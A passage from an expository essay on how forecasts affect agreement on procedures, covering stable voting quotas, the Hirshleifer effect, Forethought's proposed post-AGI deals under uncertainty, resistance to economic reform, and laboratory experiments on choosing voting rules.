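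Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a person would choose unanimity if reaching agreement cost nothing. This model also assumes no decision costs, but majority rule does best in it because a blocked change counts as a loss. Someone who wants a change and can't get it loses as much as someone who must accept a change they oppose. If people cared much more about avoiding unwanted changes than about getting the ones they wanted, a higher quota could do better.

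The rule with the highest total is not always every voter's favourite, but it is if all the voters have the same *p*. They then all prefer majority rule. Even if each has only a 1% chance of supporting the change, they prefer majority rule to a high quota. This is because when the group splits unevenly, each voter is more likely to be on the larger side, so each wants the larger side to win.

In that society anyone can predict the result with near certainty, because the status quo will almost always win. The voters still agree on a rule, and nobody has a reason to skew it in their own favor, because nobody expects to differ from the others. So being able to predict the result divides people only if they also know something about who will be on which side.

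### When voters can guess which side they will be on

Barbera and Jackson called a quota of *s* votes self-stable if no other quota can win the *s* votes needed to replace it. This test is easier to pass than Koray's, because the existing rule only has to avoid defeat by a rival. But a rule can still fail it when some people are more likely than others to want change.

Suppose four of ten voters each have a 1% chance of supporting the change and the other six each have a 99% chance. The six like a quota of four best. If exactly three people supported the change, they would almost certainly all come from the six, so each of the six would have slightly less than an even chance of being among them. If exactly four people supported it, that chance would be nearly two in three. Each of the six therefore wants the change to pass with four supporters but not with three. By similar reasoning, the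 other four voters like a quota of eight best.

With ten voters, majority rule requires six votes. It is not self-stable here, because six voters want a quota of four and have enough votes to adopt it. They could also lower a quota of five to four. A quota of four is unstable too, because the four conservatives have enough votes to raise it again. Quotas below four or above eight are unstable because everyone prefers four to any lower quota and eight to any higher one. Only seven and eight, which favour the minority, are self-stable, since neither side has seven votes. The most efficient rule is therefore unstable.

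Some societies have no self-stable quota at all, as in this example with five voters.

| | Chance of supporting the change | Preferred quota |
|---|---|---|
| Voters 1, 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Voter 4 | 3/8 | 3 |
| Voter 5 | 3/16 | 4 |

Everyone would raise a quota of one and lower a quota of five. Voters 1 to 4 would lower a quota of four to three. Voters 1, 2 and 3 would then lower it to two, but voters 4 and 5 would then have enough votes to raise it back to three. The group could switch between two and three indefinitely. By the formula above, though, voters 1, 2 and 3 each raise their chance of getting their way by only about a fifth of a percentage point when they lower the quota from three to two. They do it anyway because they care only about getting their way, so even a slight concern for stability would end the cycle.

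This example depends on quotas below half. Barbera and Jackson proved that if a society rules those out, it always has at least one self-stable quota. They also considered constitutions with two rules, a quota *s* for ordinary decisions and a quota *S* for changing *s*. Majority rule with unanimity for amendments is stable in every society they modelled. Majority rule with a two-thirds requirement for amendments is more familiar but can be unstable. If eleven of sixteen voters are each 99% likely to support changes and the other five are each 1% likely, the eleven want a quota below a majority, and they make up just over two-thirds of the voters, which is enough to adopt it.

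Forecasts matter here because they change the probabilities people assign to outcomes. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) distinguishes institutions that are stable for some beliefs from those that are stable for all beliefs. A constitution that survives only because people are unsure where they will stand may fall when a forecaster tells them. In Barbera and Jackson's model, majority rule with unanimity for amendments would survive any such news, but only because a single voter can block a change to the quota. The members might intensely dislike the rule for opposite reasons and still be unable to replace it.

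In a very large population, the outcome of a vote may be predictable even without a forecaster. Barbera and Jackson deliberately studied finite groups. In an infinite population with independent preferences, the share of people supporting the change would be practically certain, which would remove the uncertainty their results depend on. The same would be nearly true of a vote among billions of people if their opinions were independent. But real opinions often move together, as when an event or an argument sways millions of people at once, so some uncertainty would usually remain.

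### When everyone knows who wants what

Barbera and Jackson assumed that any vote on the rule takes place before people know their preferences. They argued that a vote held afterward would make no difference if it used the same quota. Suppose ten people need seven votes to pass a change or to alter the quota. If six of them want the change, it fails, and they would like to lower the quota to six, but they are one vote short. If seven want the change, it passes, and the three opponents are too few to raise the quota.

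Barbera and Jackson stated this argument for every quota, but it works only for quotas of more than half. Suppose four votes are enough both to pass a change and to alter the quota, and the group splits five to five. The supporters can pass the change, but the opponents can also raise the quota to six, and if they do that first, the change fails.

The argument also fails when changing the rule takes fewer votes than winning under it. Suppose that the ten voters need seven votes to approve a school bond but only six to change that requirement, and that six of them support the bond. The bond fails under the existing rule, so the six lower the requirement to six and then approve the bond. All ten might once have agreed on the seven-vote requirement to protect minorities. Once people know where everyone stands, minorities are protected only by the six-vote requirement for changing the rule.

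California had a constitution of this type. School bond and tax measures needed two-thirds of the vote, but voters could change that requirement through a ballot proposition, which needed only a simple majority. In 2000, 53.4% of voters approved Proposition 39, which lowered the requirement to 55%. That majority would have been too small to approve a bond under either requirement. Because Proposition 39 applied to a whole class of future measures, its supporters were probably choosing a general policy and not just trying to pass a particular bond.

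The vote on P and Q has the same structure. Two of the three groups can choose the procedure, but they cannot get the answer they want from the assembly in procedure P. When a majority can replace a procedure but cannot win under it, a forecast of the result gives them a reason to replace the procedure.

### Knowing one's own preferences and knowing other people's

Voters may also know their own preferences without knowing anyone else's. In *Stable constitutions*, Jeong and Kim (2023) compared this interim stage with the ex ante stage, before people know their own preferences, and the ex post stage, when everyone's preferences are public. Among voting rules that treat voters alike, they identified all the constitutions that are stable at the interim stage and found that exactly the same ones are stable ex post.

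People who know they want a change can never do worse with a lower quota, whatever the others want, and people who oppose it can never do worse with a higher one. Each person can therefore choose between quotas knowing only their own preference about the change.

Groups A, B and C also knew what they wanted before the forecast, but they could not tell from that whether to prefer P or Q. A low quota clearly favours change, but nobody can tell from the design of an assembly or a panel which of them will favour settling the stars. A forecast therefore matters much more for procedures like P and Q than Jeong and Kim's result might suggest.

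Jeong and Kim (2024), in *On the (robust) ex post stability of constitutions*, worked out which constitutions are stable when preferences are public and how this relates to stability ex ante. They also examined what happens when voters can propose different sets of rival rules. Knowing preferences can also make a rule more stable. In the society with no self-stable quota, three of the five voters would replace majority rule while they could only guess at their future preferences. Once all five knew what they wanted, no vote on the quota under majority rule could change the result, so nobody would gain by replacing it.

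### Ways around the impossibility

Koray's theorem allows voters to have any preferences, and dropping that assumption is one way to avoid its conclusion. Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. The answers to the settlement question have a natural order: stay, settle only the nearest systems, settle widely. Groups A and B have single-peaked preferences in this order, but Group C does not, because it likes the middle answer least. Its members may think a half-hearted effort combines the disadvantages of both extremes.

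If C instead ranked the answers Y, Z, X, the cycle would disappear. Z would beat both X and Y in two-way votes, which makes it a strong Condorcet winner, and procedure R would beat both P and Q. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman proved that the Condorcet rule selects itself when the voters' preferences always produce such a winner. A majority prefers that winner to any other alternative a rival rule would elect, so a majority also prefers the Condorcet rule. No other unanimous and neutral rule that treats all voters alike passes the test under these conditions.

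This escape restores stability but not neutrality. Groups B and C would both prefer R to P, and A and B would both prefer R to Q, but only because of the answer R will yield. They would switch if the forecaster announced a correction. It is also unclear how often moral disagreements fit on a single line, since people sometimes think a compromise is worse than either principle applied in full.

Another approach is to limit the rivals. Koray and Slinko argued that a rule should not have to defeat ridiculous rivals that no society would consider. They allowed only rules that always choose an efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody could improve on for some people without making others worse off. Given a sufficiently varied set of such rivals, only two types of efficient rule select themselves. One is dictatorship. The other always chooses the efficient outcome that one particular voter likes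 least. They pointed out that the second type takes everyone's opinion into account and gives nobody an unfair advantage, but few groups would want to adopt it.

Like Barbera and Jackson, other researchers have weakened the test itself. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) proves that any oligarchy passes one of these weaker tests. An oligarchy is a rule under which a decision is adopted exactly when every member of one fixed group supports it. Every rule that passes the test gives at least one voter a veto, because that voter belongs to every winning coalition. Here too, a rule survives because some people can block its replacement, whatever the other voters think of its merits.

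All these results assume that voters rank rules only by the outcomes they expect, which Hermida-Rivera and Kerman call the consequentialist approach. In the formula for groups A, B and C, this means setting every merit score *m* to zero. Koray and Slinko mention that another theorist, Houy, made the opposite assumption. His voters ignore the immediate results and judge rules by their intrinsic value, so they may object to a dictatorship even if it would benefit them. Koray and Slinko thought this an important point but doubted that people can ignore consequences completely, and suggested that future work might combine the two approaches. Group C already combined them when it stayed with P with only half a point at stake in the answer.

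## Economic models of agreements that depend on uncertainty

In the voting models, a forecast changes which rule people prefer. It can also do more direct harm by preventing a bargain that would have helped everybody. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract while neither knows whether the house will burn down, but once they know, one of them has no reason to sign.

### How a forecast can make everyone worse off

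Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. One farmer works a hillside that yields 100 units of corn in a wet year and 25 in a dry one. Another works a valley floor that floods, so it yields 25 in a wet year and 100 in a dry one. The numbers come from a risk-sharing example in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Both farmers dislike risk because the utility of a harvest is its square root, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

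On their own, each farmer expects a utility of 7.5, the average of 10 and 5. If they agree to pool their corn, each gets 62.5 units whatever the weather, which has a utility of about 7.9.

Suppose a forecaster announces the weather before the farmers sign. The farmer who is about to harvest 100 units has no reason to share, so one farmer gets a utility of 10 and the other gets 5. Before the announcement, neither knows which farmer they will be, so the prospect of a forecast lowers each one's expected utility from 7.9 back to 7.5. Each would give up as much as 6.25 units of corn to prevent the announcement.

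Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, reached this conclusion for a whole market. People who own different assets and dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they have traded. Economists now call the loss from such early news the Hirshleifer effect. The announcement does no harm if the farmers have already signed, because their contract covers both kinds of year.

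The effect also depends on what else people can do with the news. If the farmers heard the forecast in time to plant a crop that raised every harvest by more than a ninth, both would be better off despite losing their insurance. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, call the gain from better decisions the Blackwell effect and weigh it against the Hirshleifer effect. Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021), in *The Two Faces of Information*, give the example of a map showing where a disease is common. Residents can use it to protect their health, but those in the worst places will have houses that are worth less. In their model, publishing such information does harm if people can do little to protect themselves and could otherwise have traded the risk cheaply.

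Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, proved that better information makes everyone worse off in economies whose total demand matches that of a single imaginary person who owns all the wealth. But Denderski and Stoltenberg (2020), in *Risk Sharing with Private and Public Information*, found that better public information can improve risk sharing when contracts are hard to enforce and people also have useful private information about their future incomes.

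The choice between the assembly (P) and the panel (Q) does not fit Hirshleifer's result, because a forecast helps two of the groups. Suppose each procedure is equally likely to yield X or Y, independently of the other, and a forecaster will announce both results before the vote. B and C can then pick whichever procedure yields Y, if either does. They expect 10.25 points each, compared with 8 without a forecaster, while A expects only 5.25. B and C would therefore give up some points to hear the forecast, and A would give up some to suppress it. In the farmers' case, everyone loses because neither farmer knows in advance which of them the forecast will benefit. Groups that already know what they want, and know that they are in the majority, do not have this reason to avoid a forecast.

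### Deals to make early or not at all

Forethought argues that some deals benefit all parties only while the parties are uncertain about the same thing, so they must make those deals early or not at all. Its paper concerns the period before an intelligence explosion, in which AI would drive extremely rapid progress in AI itself and many other fields. Forethought was responding to the view, held by many people, that humanity should put off binding decisions until it understands the resulting world and has had time to reflect.

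The main example is a deal between the US and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. The winner would hold 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of what it holds, so it values going from 10 units to 100 as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Without a deal, each country ends up with a utility of either 4 or 0. The average is 2, which is the utility of holding 100 units for certain. An equal split would guarantee each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

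If the US has a probability *p* of winning, its expected utility from the race is 4*p*, so it will accept any guaranteed share above 10<sup>4*p*</sup> units. The utility of 5,000 units is about 3.7, so the US prefers an equal split to the race if 4*p* is less than 3.7, or *p* is below about 0.92. China wins with probability 1 − *p*, so it likewise prefers an equal split if *p* is above about 0.08. Outside that range, the favourite prefers the race.

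The countries can still make an unequal deal, but they have less and less to gain from it.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US will accept | Least China will accept | Left over to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The last column is the surplus from a deal, which is what remains of the 10,000 units after each country receives just enough to give up the race. If the odds are even today and a forecaster is about to name one country the 90% favourite, the surplus will fall from 9,800 units to 6,016, whichever country is named.

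Better forecasts shrink the surplus on average even if the odds are already uneven. Suppose the US has an 80% chance, which gives a surplus of 8,409 units, and the next forecast is equally likely to lower that chance to 60% or raise it to 100%. The surplus would be 9,709 units at 60% and zero at 100%, an average of about 4,850. More generally, if people reason consistently, the average of tomorrow's possible estimates must equal today's estimate. Because the surplus is a concave function of *p* (its graph bends downwards everywhere), its average across those possible estimates is lower than its value at today's estimate.

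The favourite may still want to wait, because its bargaining position is likely to improve. Forethought answered that the weaker side can offer the favourite a larger share now, taken from the surplus that delay would destroy.

These figures depend heavily on using a logarithm to value resources. A country that valued every unit equally would expect 5,000.5 units from an even race, so it would turn down the equal split. Forethought noted that people with impartial moral aims may value resources in almost this way, since twice the resources might do twice the good.

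Such differences in attitude make a second kind of deal possible, about the size of the total rather than how it is shared. Suppose Annie and Bob will each own 100 units if private buyers can acquire resources in space and 10 units if they cannot, and the two cases are equally likely. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units in the good case, and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 in the bad case. The deal raises Annie's expected holdings from 55 units to 66. It also raises the value of Bob's prospects to him, from the equivalent of 31.6 guaranteed units to 35.5.

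### Betting on the conclusions of moral reflection

Forethought's third kind of deal depends on what people will learn about morality. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best world is the one with the most total welfare, which is roughly the view called totalism. If totalism is correct, resources can do a hundred times as much good. Ava cares only about doing good, so she wants resources mainly in that case. Ben values them equally either way. Each will have 50 units. They agree that Ben will give Ava all 50 of his if later reflection shows that totalism is correct, and that Ava will give Ben 6 of hers if it does not. The deal raises Ben's expected holdings from 50 units to 50.4, and the good Ava expects to do from 545 to about 1,040.

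Moral questions are rarely settled firmly enough to compel agreement, so Forethought suggested having an AI arbiter decide who has won the bet. Ava and Ben would choose a developer they both roughly trust, agree on the exact wording of the question and when to put it to a model, and perhaps require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour first. The model would review the state of the debate, reason for itself, and rule for one of them or cancel the bet. It would have no personal ties to either, and its biases might be easier to audit than a human judge's. Forethought conceded that "the choice of model and prompt itself becomes a negotiation", but thought people could agree on terms while the answer was still unknown.

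That negotiation is a choice of procedure, so a forecast can affect it as one affected the vote on P and Q. At a price of 6 units, Ben gains from the bet only if the chance of a ruling for totalism is below about 10.7%. If he learned that one candidate model had a 15% chance of ruling that way, he would reject it or ask for about 9 units.

Unlike a vote, a bet has a price, which can make up for a known leaning in the arbiter. Ava and Ben can keep adjusting the terms as forecasts improve, until the ruling is practically certain and there is nothing left to bet on. The problem is worse if only one of them has the forecast. Hirshleifer showed that a trader who secretly knows the future can profit at everyone else's expense by selling claims that only the trader knows are worthless. If Ben suspected that Ava had already tested the model on the agreed question, he would be wise to refuse the bet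 at any price.

Forethought's deals do not require the parties to disagree about the odds, but disagreement can help. When finm summarised the paper on the EA Forum in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a reader called OscarD proposed a bolder deal. The US and China would build a superintelligent AI together and train it through a process of moral reflection. Each would presumably agree because it expected the process to vindicate its own system, liberalism for the US and Chinese socialism for China. The two scientists who disagreed about the mass of the electron had the same kind of reason to agree on a method.

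Hirshleifer had described such agreements decades earlier, using horse racing. Suppose a race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure of winning might expect to make $90 from betting, which is too little to pay for the race alone. But several owners, each sure of their own horse, could share the cost and hold the race. Hirshleifer concluded that people with conflicting beliefs may agree on a procedure for finding out the truth even when it costs more than the truth is worth. Their agreement is weak evidence that the procedure is good.

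### Keeping an early promise

A deal made under uncertainty has to hold once the uncertainty is gone, when at least one party will usually wish it had not signed. Forethought treated this as a serious objection to its proposal, especially for great powers, because no higher authority can enforce their agreements. A country about to gain control of nearly everything also need not fear sanctions or a bad reputation.

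Forethought's first reply was that the two countries could grow at the same pace. Each would monitor the other and retaliate against small breaches, so that neither got far enough ahead to gain by breaking the deal outright. Nuclear arms treaties such as SALT and START relied on such monitoring. However, a country might build the decisive technology in secret. The countries might also sign for a limited period and then renegotiate, as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed after 30 years. But the new terms would reflect which country was stronger by then, and both might race to get stronger as the date approached.

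The other replies rely on AI. Each country could hand enforcement to AI systems that would punish a breach even by their own country, or the two could jointly build an impartial force controlled by such systems. Forethought was more hopeful than not that some combination would work, but admitted leaders might find these arrangements too strange to trust.

Courts can enforce private deals, but in common-law countries they generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that does not exist yet. If governments auction the resources of space, people can put money in escrow now and spend their winnings at the auction. If governments give the resources away instead, most future wealth will arrive as a windfall that nobody can reliably pledge in advance.

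The other main objection was that people would be making enormous decisions before they were wise enough. Forethought was less concerned about people who regret losing a bet than about people who later realize they had reasoned poorly, even given what they knew when they signed. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares. They sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

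Forethought responded by proposing to test whether people understand a deal before they enter it, limit each person's stake to perhaps 10% of their future resources, and void deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. It acknowledged that voiding deals requires somebody who can tell a real mistake from a loser's regret. In reply to finm, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested taking voiding further. People could agree now only on general principles of exchange and leave wiser successors to work out fair terms. This would protect people from their present errors, but it would replace a deal about outcomes with another procedure whose result somebody might forecast.

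### When uncertainty prevents a good decision

In the models so far, uncertainty has helped people agree on something that benefits them all, but it can also lead them to reject it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, asked why governments so often fail to adopt reforms, such as freer trade, that would make their countries richer.

In their example, 40% of people work in industries that will gain from a reform, and 60% work in industries that will shrink. Everybody knows that a third of the people in the shrinking industries will move and gain too, but nobody knows which third. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2. The reform would leave 60% of the population better off. Before the vote, however, each person in the shrinking industries has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of about 0.067. They all vote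 against the reform, and it fails by 60% to 40%.

None of these voters dislikes risk, and all of them know how the reform will affect the country as a whole, but not how it will affect them personally. Behind this veil of uncertainty, the people in the shrinking industries unanimously reject the reform, even though it would have produced a net gain. A forecaster who could name the winners in advance would reverse the result.

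Uncertainty can also lead voters to adopt a reform that most of them will come to dislike. Suppose only 10% of people work in the favoured industries. Another 20% will join them, each winner will gain 0.3, and the remaining 70% will lose 0.067 each. People outside the favoured industries expect a small gain of about 0.015, so everybody votes for the reform. But Fernandez and Rodrik pointed out that this mistake is less lasting than rejecting a good reform. Voters who adopt a bad reform find out who has lost and can repeal it, while those who reject a good one learn nothing and will probably reject it again.

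Fernandez and Rodrik thought this might explain what happened in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's firmest defender. A 2004 comment on their paper, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, offered a different reason why reforms last. People respond to a reform by moving into the activities that benefit from it, and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known at the start how they would fare. A reform's later popularity is therefore poor evidence that a fully informed public would have chosen it. The same caution applies to a long process of moral reflection, because participants may endorse its conclusions partly because the process has changed them.

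### Paying the losers

Once people know who will gain and who will lose, they can agree on compensation. In a population of 100, the first of these reforms produces total gains of 12 and total losses of 8. If each of the 60 winners paid 0.14 into a fund and each of the 40 losers received 0.21 from it, each winner would keep a gain of 0.06 and each loser would have a net gain of 0.01, so everyone could support the reform.

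In principle, before anyone knew who the winners were, the government could promise to compensate the losers. Fernandez and Rodrik doubted that voters could rely on this promise, because the winners would be a majority after the reform and could vote to stop paying. The state must also be able to find the winners and tax them. *State capacity, redistributive compensation and the political economy of economic policy reform* (Jain and Majumdar, 2016) notes that many states have only a limited ability to do this. A forecast would help with both problems by identifying the winners in advance, so that the losers could demand payment before they voted.

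Some theorists hold that people who can bargain without transaction costs will adopt efficient policies however power is divided among them. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, tested in a laboratory how far this claim depends on people's ability to commit themselves. Participants reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit, but only large improvements in commitment made a significant difference. They also cooperated more than the model predicted when commitment was weak, and less when it was strong. People can therefore bargain successfully despite some distrust, but slightly better contracts may not help them much.

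Compensation could also restore agreement about P and Q. Suppose the three groups have adopted P and can replace it only by unanimous consent. After the forecast, A would lose 11 points from a switch to Q, while B and C would gain 9 each. If points can be transferred like money, B and C can each give A 7 points to accept Q. A then gains 3 points overall, and B and C gain 2 each, so all three agree again, though not neutrally.

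The terms of such a deal depend on bargaining power, and A could receive anything from 11 to 18 points. Under majority rule, A would probably receive nothing, because B and C could adopt Q without its consent. A could offer C up to 11 points to change sides, but C would lose 9 by doing so, so B could keep C's vote by offering a little more than 2.

Payment also works only if the losers will accept something in exchange. Group B may be willing to give up some comfort or money, but if its members believe that settling the stars would be a grave wrong, they may refuse any payment to allow it. The losers must also have something the winners need, such as a vote or a veto. Once the weather is known, the farmer who will harvest 25 units has nothing to offer for a share of the other's 100. A country that is certain to lose the race for a decisive strategic advantage would similarly have one unit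 to bargain with against the winner's 10,000.

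## Experiments on choosing rules with and without knowledge of one's position

In the models so far, people who know what a rule will do for them choose it for that reason. Experimenters have tested this assumption by paying people according to a group decision and letting them choose the rule for making it, either before or after they learn what they stand to gain. They usually call the first condition a veil of ignorance, but the subjects really do not know their position, so it is closer to Buchanan and Tullock's veil of uncertainty.

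In several of these experiments, each member of a group privately picks a rule, and a computer then randomly selects one member's pick and applies it. Nobody can gain by hiding their real preference, because a pick either takes effect or has no influence. This method shows which rule each person wants, but not whether the group could agree on one.

### Before and after people learn their stakes

In *Flip a coin or vote?*, Hoffmann and Renes (2021) had 150 people, mostly students in Mannheim, choose rules both before and after learning their stakes. Groups of three decided whether to carry out a project. In one version of the game, the project was equally likely to be worth €3, €1, −€1 or −€3 to each member, and members got nothing if the group rejected it. In other versions, the values ran as high as €7 or as low as −€7. Members never learned what the project was worth to the others.

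Each round offered a choice between two of these four rules:

- a majority vote;
- a reporting rule, under which members state what the project is worth to them, the project goes ahead if the reports add up to more than zero, and side payments give everyone a reason to be honest;
- automatic rejection of the project;
- a coin toss.

In the first twelve rounds, subjects chose before they knew their own values. The estimates imply that they picked the more efficient rule about three-quarters of the time, and they overwhelmingly preferred voting or reporting to automatic rejection. In the last six rounds, less than an hour later, the same subjects learned their values before choosing. Those who stood to lose from the project chose automatic rejection over the other rule on offer an estimated 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the version, while those who stood to gain chose it an estimated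 1% to 9% of the time.

If replacing automatic rejection with a vote had required everyone's consent, groups would rarely have agreed to it where gains and losses were equally likely, because a group of three would have had a seven-in-eight chance of including at least one person who stood to lose. A unanimity requirement can produce this deadlock once people can forecast the outcome.

When the alternative was a coin toss, by contrast, people on both sides generally preferred a vote, which gave them some influence. In two of the four versions, however, the data were too noisy to confirm this for every type of subject. People with opposed interests may therefore still agree on a procedure after learning their own stakes, provided the fallback is a gamble for both sides and nobody can predict the vote.

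Hoffmann and Renes found no sign that concern for others affected these choices. In two versions, the side payments under the reporting rule reduced inequality by taking money from the biggest winners, but subjects did not choose the rule more often in those versions. Subjects also responded more to what each rule paid in practice than to what it should have paid in theory, so they seem to have based their forecasts on experience.

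### When choosing the rule settles the result

In *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*, Engelmann and Grüner (2017) gave subjects even more control over the result. All subjects knew their own stakes from the start, so the experiment does not compare choices made before and after learning them. It measures how many people propose a balanced rule when they could secure the result they want.

Groups of five chose between option B, which paid nothing, and option A, which paid each member a different amount between −€7 and €7. Each member proposed a quota of one to five votes for adopting A, and the computer applied one of the proposals. A member who wanted A could propose a quota of one and vote for A, which guaranteed A if the computer picked that proposal. A member who wanted B could likewise guarantee B by proposing a quota of five and voting against A.

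The 45 subjects departed from self-interest in about a quarter of their proposals. The table leaves out cases where A was worth nothing to the subject. A compromise is either a simple majority or the quota between a simple majority and the extreme quota that best serves the subject.

| Size of the subject's own gain or loss | Self-serving quota | Compromise | Quota favouring the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
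| €1 to €7 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| €0.10 to €0.50 | 64% | 28% | 7% |

The quotas that favoured the other side were probably mistakes, and some of the compromises may have been too. Subjects compromised more often when they had little to lose, much as Group C stayed with P when it had only half a point at stake. But even with ten cents at stake, more than half of the proposals were self-serving.

In a second treatment, with 55 subjects, A gave each member a one-in-five chance of gaining €14 and a four-in-five chance of losing €1. A single winner gains more than four losers lose, so a quota of one makes the most money for the group. If everyone votes in their own interest, this quota yields €2.33 per person on average, compared with €0.48 under majority rule.

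Members who would gain €14 proposed a quota of one 88% of the time. Members who would lose €1 proposed a quota of five 56% of the time, a quota of one 19% of the time, and a simple majority only 9% of the time. Those who proposed a quota of one despite losing from it apparently accepted a small loss because somebody else might gain a lot.

Subjects were more selfish when they voted than when they proposed rules. In the first treatment, only 4% of votes went against the voter's own interest. Engelmann and Grüner suggested that people may see the choice of a rule as a matter of principle, or that proposing a rule unselfishly may make them feel entitled to vote selfishly. Groups that chose their own rules earned about €0.47 more per person in each round than groups with a fixed majority rule, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

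### Mistakes by people with nothing to protect

Hiding people's stakes removes a reason to pick a bad rule, but they may still not know which rule is good. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020) asked 130 subjects to propose quotas for groups of five. The subjects did not yet know their own stakes, but they knew the possible gains and losses and the odds of each. In one case, each member had a two-thirds chance of gaining €1.50 from a change and a one-third chance of losing €4.

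Let *E*<sub>+</sub> be the average gain of those who gain and *E*<sub>−</sub> the average loss of those who lose. The quota that makes the most money for the group on average is

5*E*<sub>−</sub> / (*E*<sub>−</sub> + *E*<sub>+</sub>), rounded up.

The best quota in this case is 20/5.5, or about 3.6, which rounds up to four votes. Two people who lose €4 each lose more in total than the other three gain, so two opponents should be enough to block the change. The odds of gaining or losing don't affect the best quota, because the vote itself shows how many people are on each side.

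At this stage, all the members of a group had the same financial interest, but they did not propose the same rules. Only 34% of proposals were for the best quota. When the best rule required all five votes, 48% of proposals were for that rule, while 10% would have let a single supporter force the change through. Subjects tended to propose higher quotas when losses became more likely, although the odds should not have mattered. On average, the proposed rules would have captured 63% of the achievable gains, more than a fixed majority rule would have.

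In Vanberg and Buchanan's terms, these subjects differed mainly in their theories and hardly at all in their interests. Better general knowledge of how quotas work would probably have brought their proposals closer together, without anyone having to forecast who would win a particular vote.

### When a position reveals less about the result

Weber (2014), in *Choosing Voting Systems behind the Veil of Ignorance*, studied assemblies in which each group has one representative, as in the Council of the European Union. In Amsterdam, 223 subjects compared voting systems for groups of different sizes. Some knew which group they would join and some did not, but none knew which decision they would want the assembly to make, because the computer assigned those preferences later. Subjects in the assembly's groups earned €12.50 if its decision matched their preference.

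Subjects who knew which group they were in mostly chose systems that gave that group more influence. In one case, members of the smallest group had a 66% chance of getting their way under one system and 53% under another, a difference worth about €1.56 to each of them. They tended to choose the first system, while members of the largest group tended to choose the second, under which they did better.

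Subjects who did not know their group preferred systems that gave each group power in proportion to its size. The main alternative, which many scholars had recommended for the EU, was based on the square root of group size. Subjects chose proportional power over this alternative about 63% of the time, even in a treatment where both offered them practically the same chance of success. Expected earnings can't explain that preference, so subjects may have been judging the systems' merits. Weber suggested that proportional power fits an intuitive sense of what a good voting system is. But the data are noisy. Subjects saw the systems only as coloured diagrams, and more than a third said they had chosen more or less at random.

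Bol, Blais and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing an Electoral Rule*, found a weaker effect of knowing one's position. They assigned 252 subjects in France and Britain positions on a scale from 0 to 20, with five candidates spaced evenly along it. Subjects earned more the closer the winning candidate was to them. Each session of 21 people held four elections under plurality and four under approval voting, in which voters can support as many candidates as they like. Subjects then received new positions and chose a rule for two more elections, once knowing their position and once without knowing it.

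Subjects chose approval voting 60% of the time when they knew their position and 62% of the time when they did not. Much of the self-interest in their choices could cancel out in these totals, because each rule helps some positions and hurts others. Between the two choices, 30% of subjects switched rules, though some of them may have been undecided. When subjects knew their position, those whom approval voting had favoured most were about 30 percentage points more likely to choose it than those it had favoured least, but this estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

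The results may differ from Hoffmann and Renes's because of how much subjects could predict. Everybody knew what automatic rejection would do, but plurality and approval voting had produced similar winners, so even subjects who knew their position could only roughly guess which rule would pay them more. This corresponds to a small difference between the two probabilities in the formula for the three groups.

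Bol and colleagues also asked subjects how much they valued equality in society. Approval voting had spread the earnings more widely, with 19 of the 21 people in an average session earning something, against an average of 17 to 18 under plurality. The most egalitarian subjects were more likely than the least egalitarian to choose approval voting, by about 30 percentage points when positions were hidden and 15 when they were known, though the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. In sessions where the two rules had spread the earnings about equally, egalitarian views made no difference to the choice. Egalitarians therefore seem to have chosen approval voting for its results rather than for the way it works.

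### Voters in a real election

Outside the laboratory, most voters know which candidate they support and may have some idea of which rules would help that candidate. For *Citizens’ preferences about voting rules*, Blais, Laslier and colleagues invited people online during the 2012 French presidential election to vote for the real candidates under four systems and then say which system they liked most. The systems were the official two-round election, a single round, approval voting and the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates.

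Participants preferred systems that benefited their favourite candidate. Ideology also played a part, since right-wing voters were more supportive of the one-round and two-round systems, which let people vote for only one candidate at a time. However, these voters had chosen their politics, whereas laboratory subjects receive their positions at random. A voter's general outlook might influence both their choice of candidate and their idea of a good election, so it is harder to separate support for a system that helps their candidate from support for a system they think is good.

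Some evidence suggests that party loyalty matters less when citizens have time to study the options together. Bol and colleagues cite a 2011 book by Patrick Fournier and others that describes members of citizens' assemblies on electoral reform as "completely unmoved by their personal partisan inclinations". Bol and colleagues also cite a later study with evidence to the contrary.

### Hiding positions but showing the results

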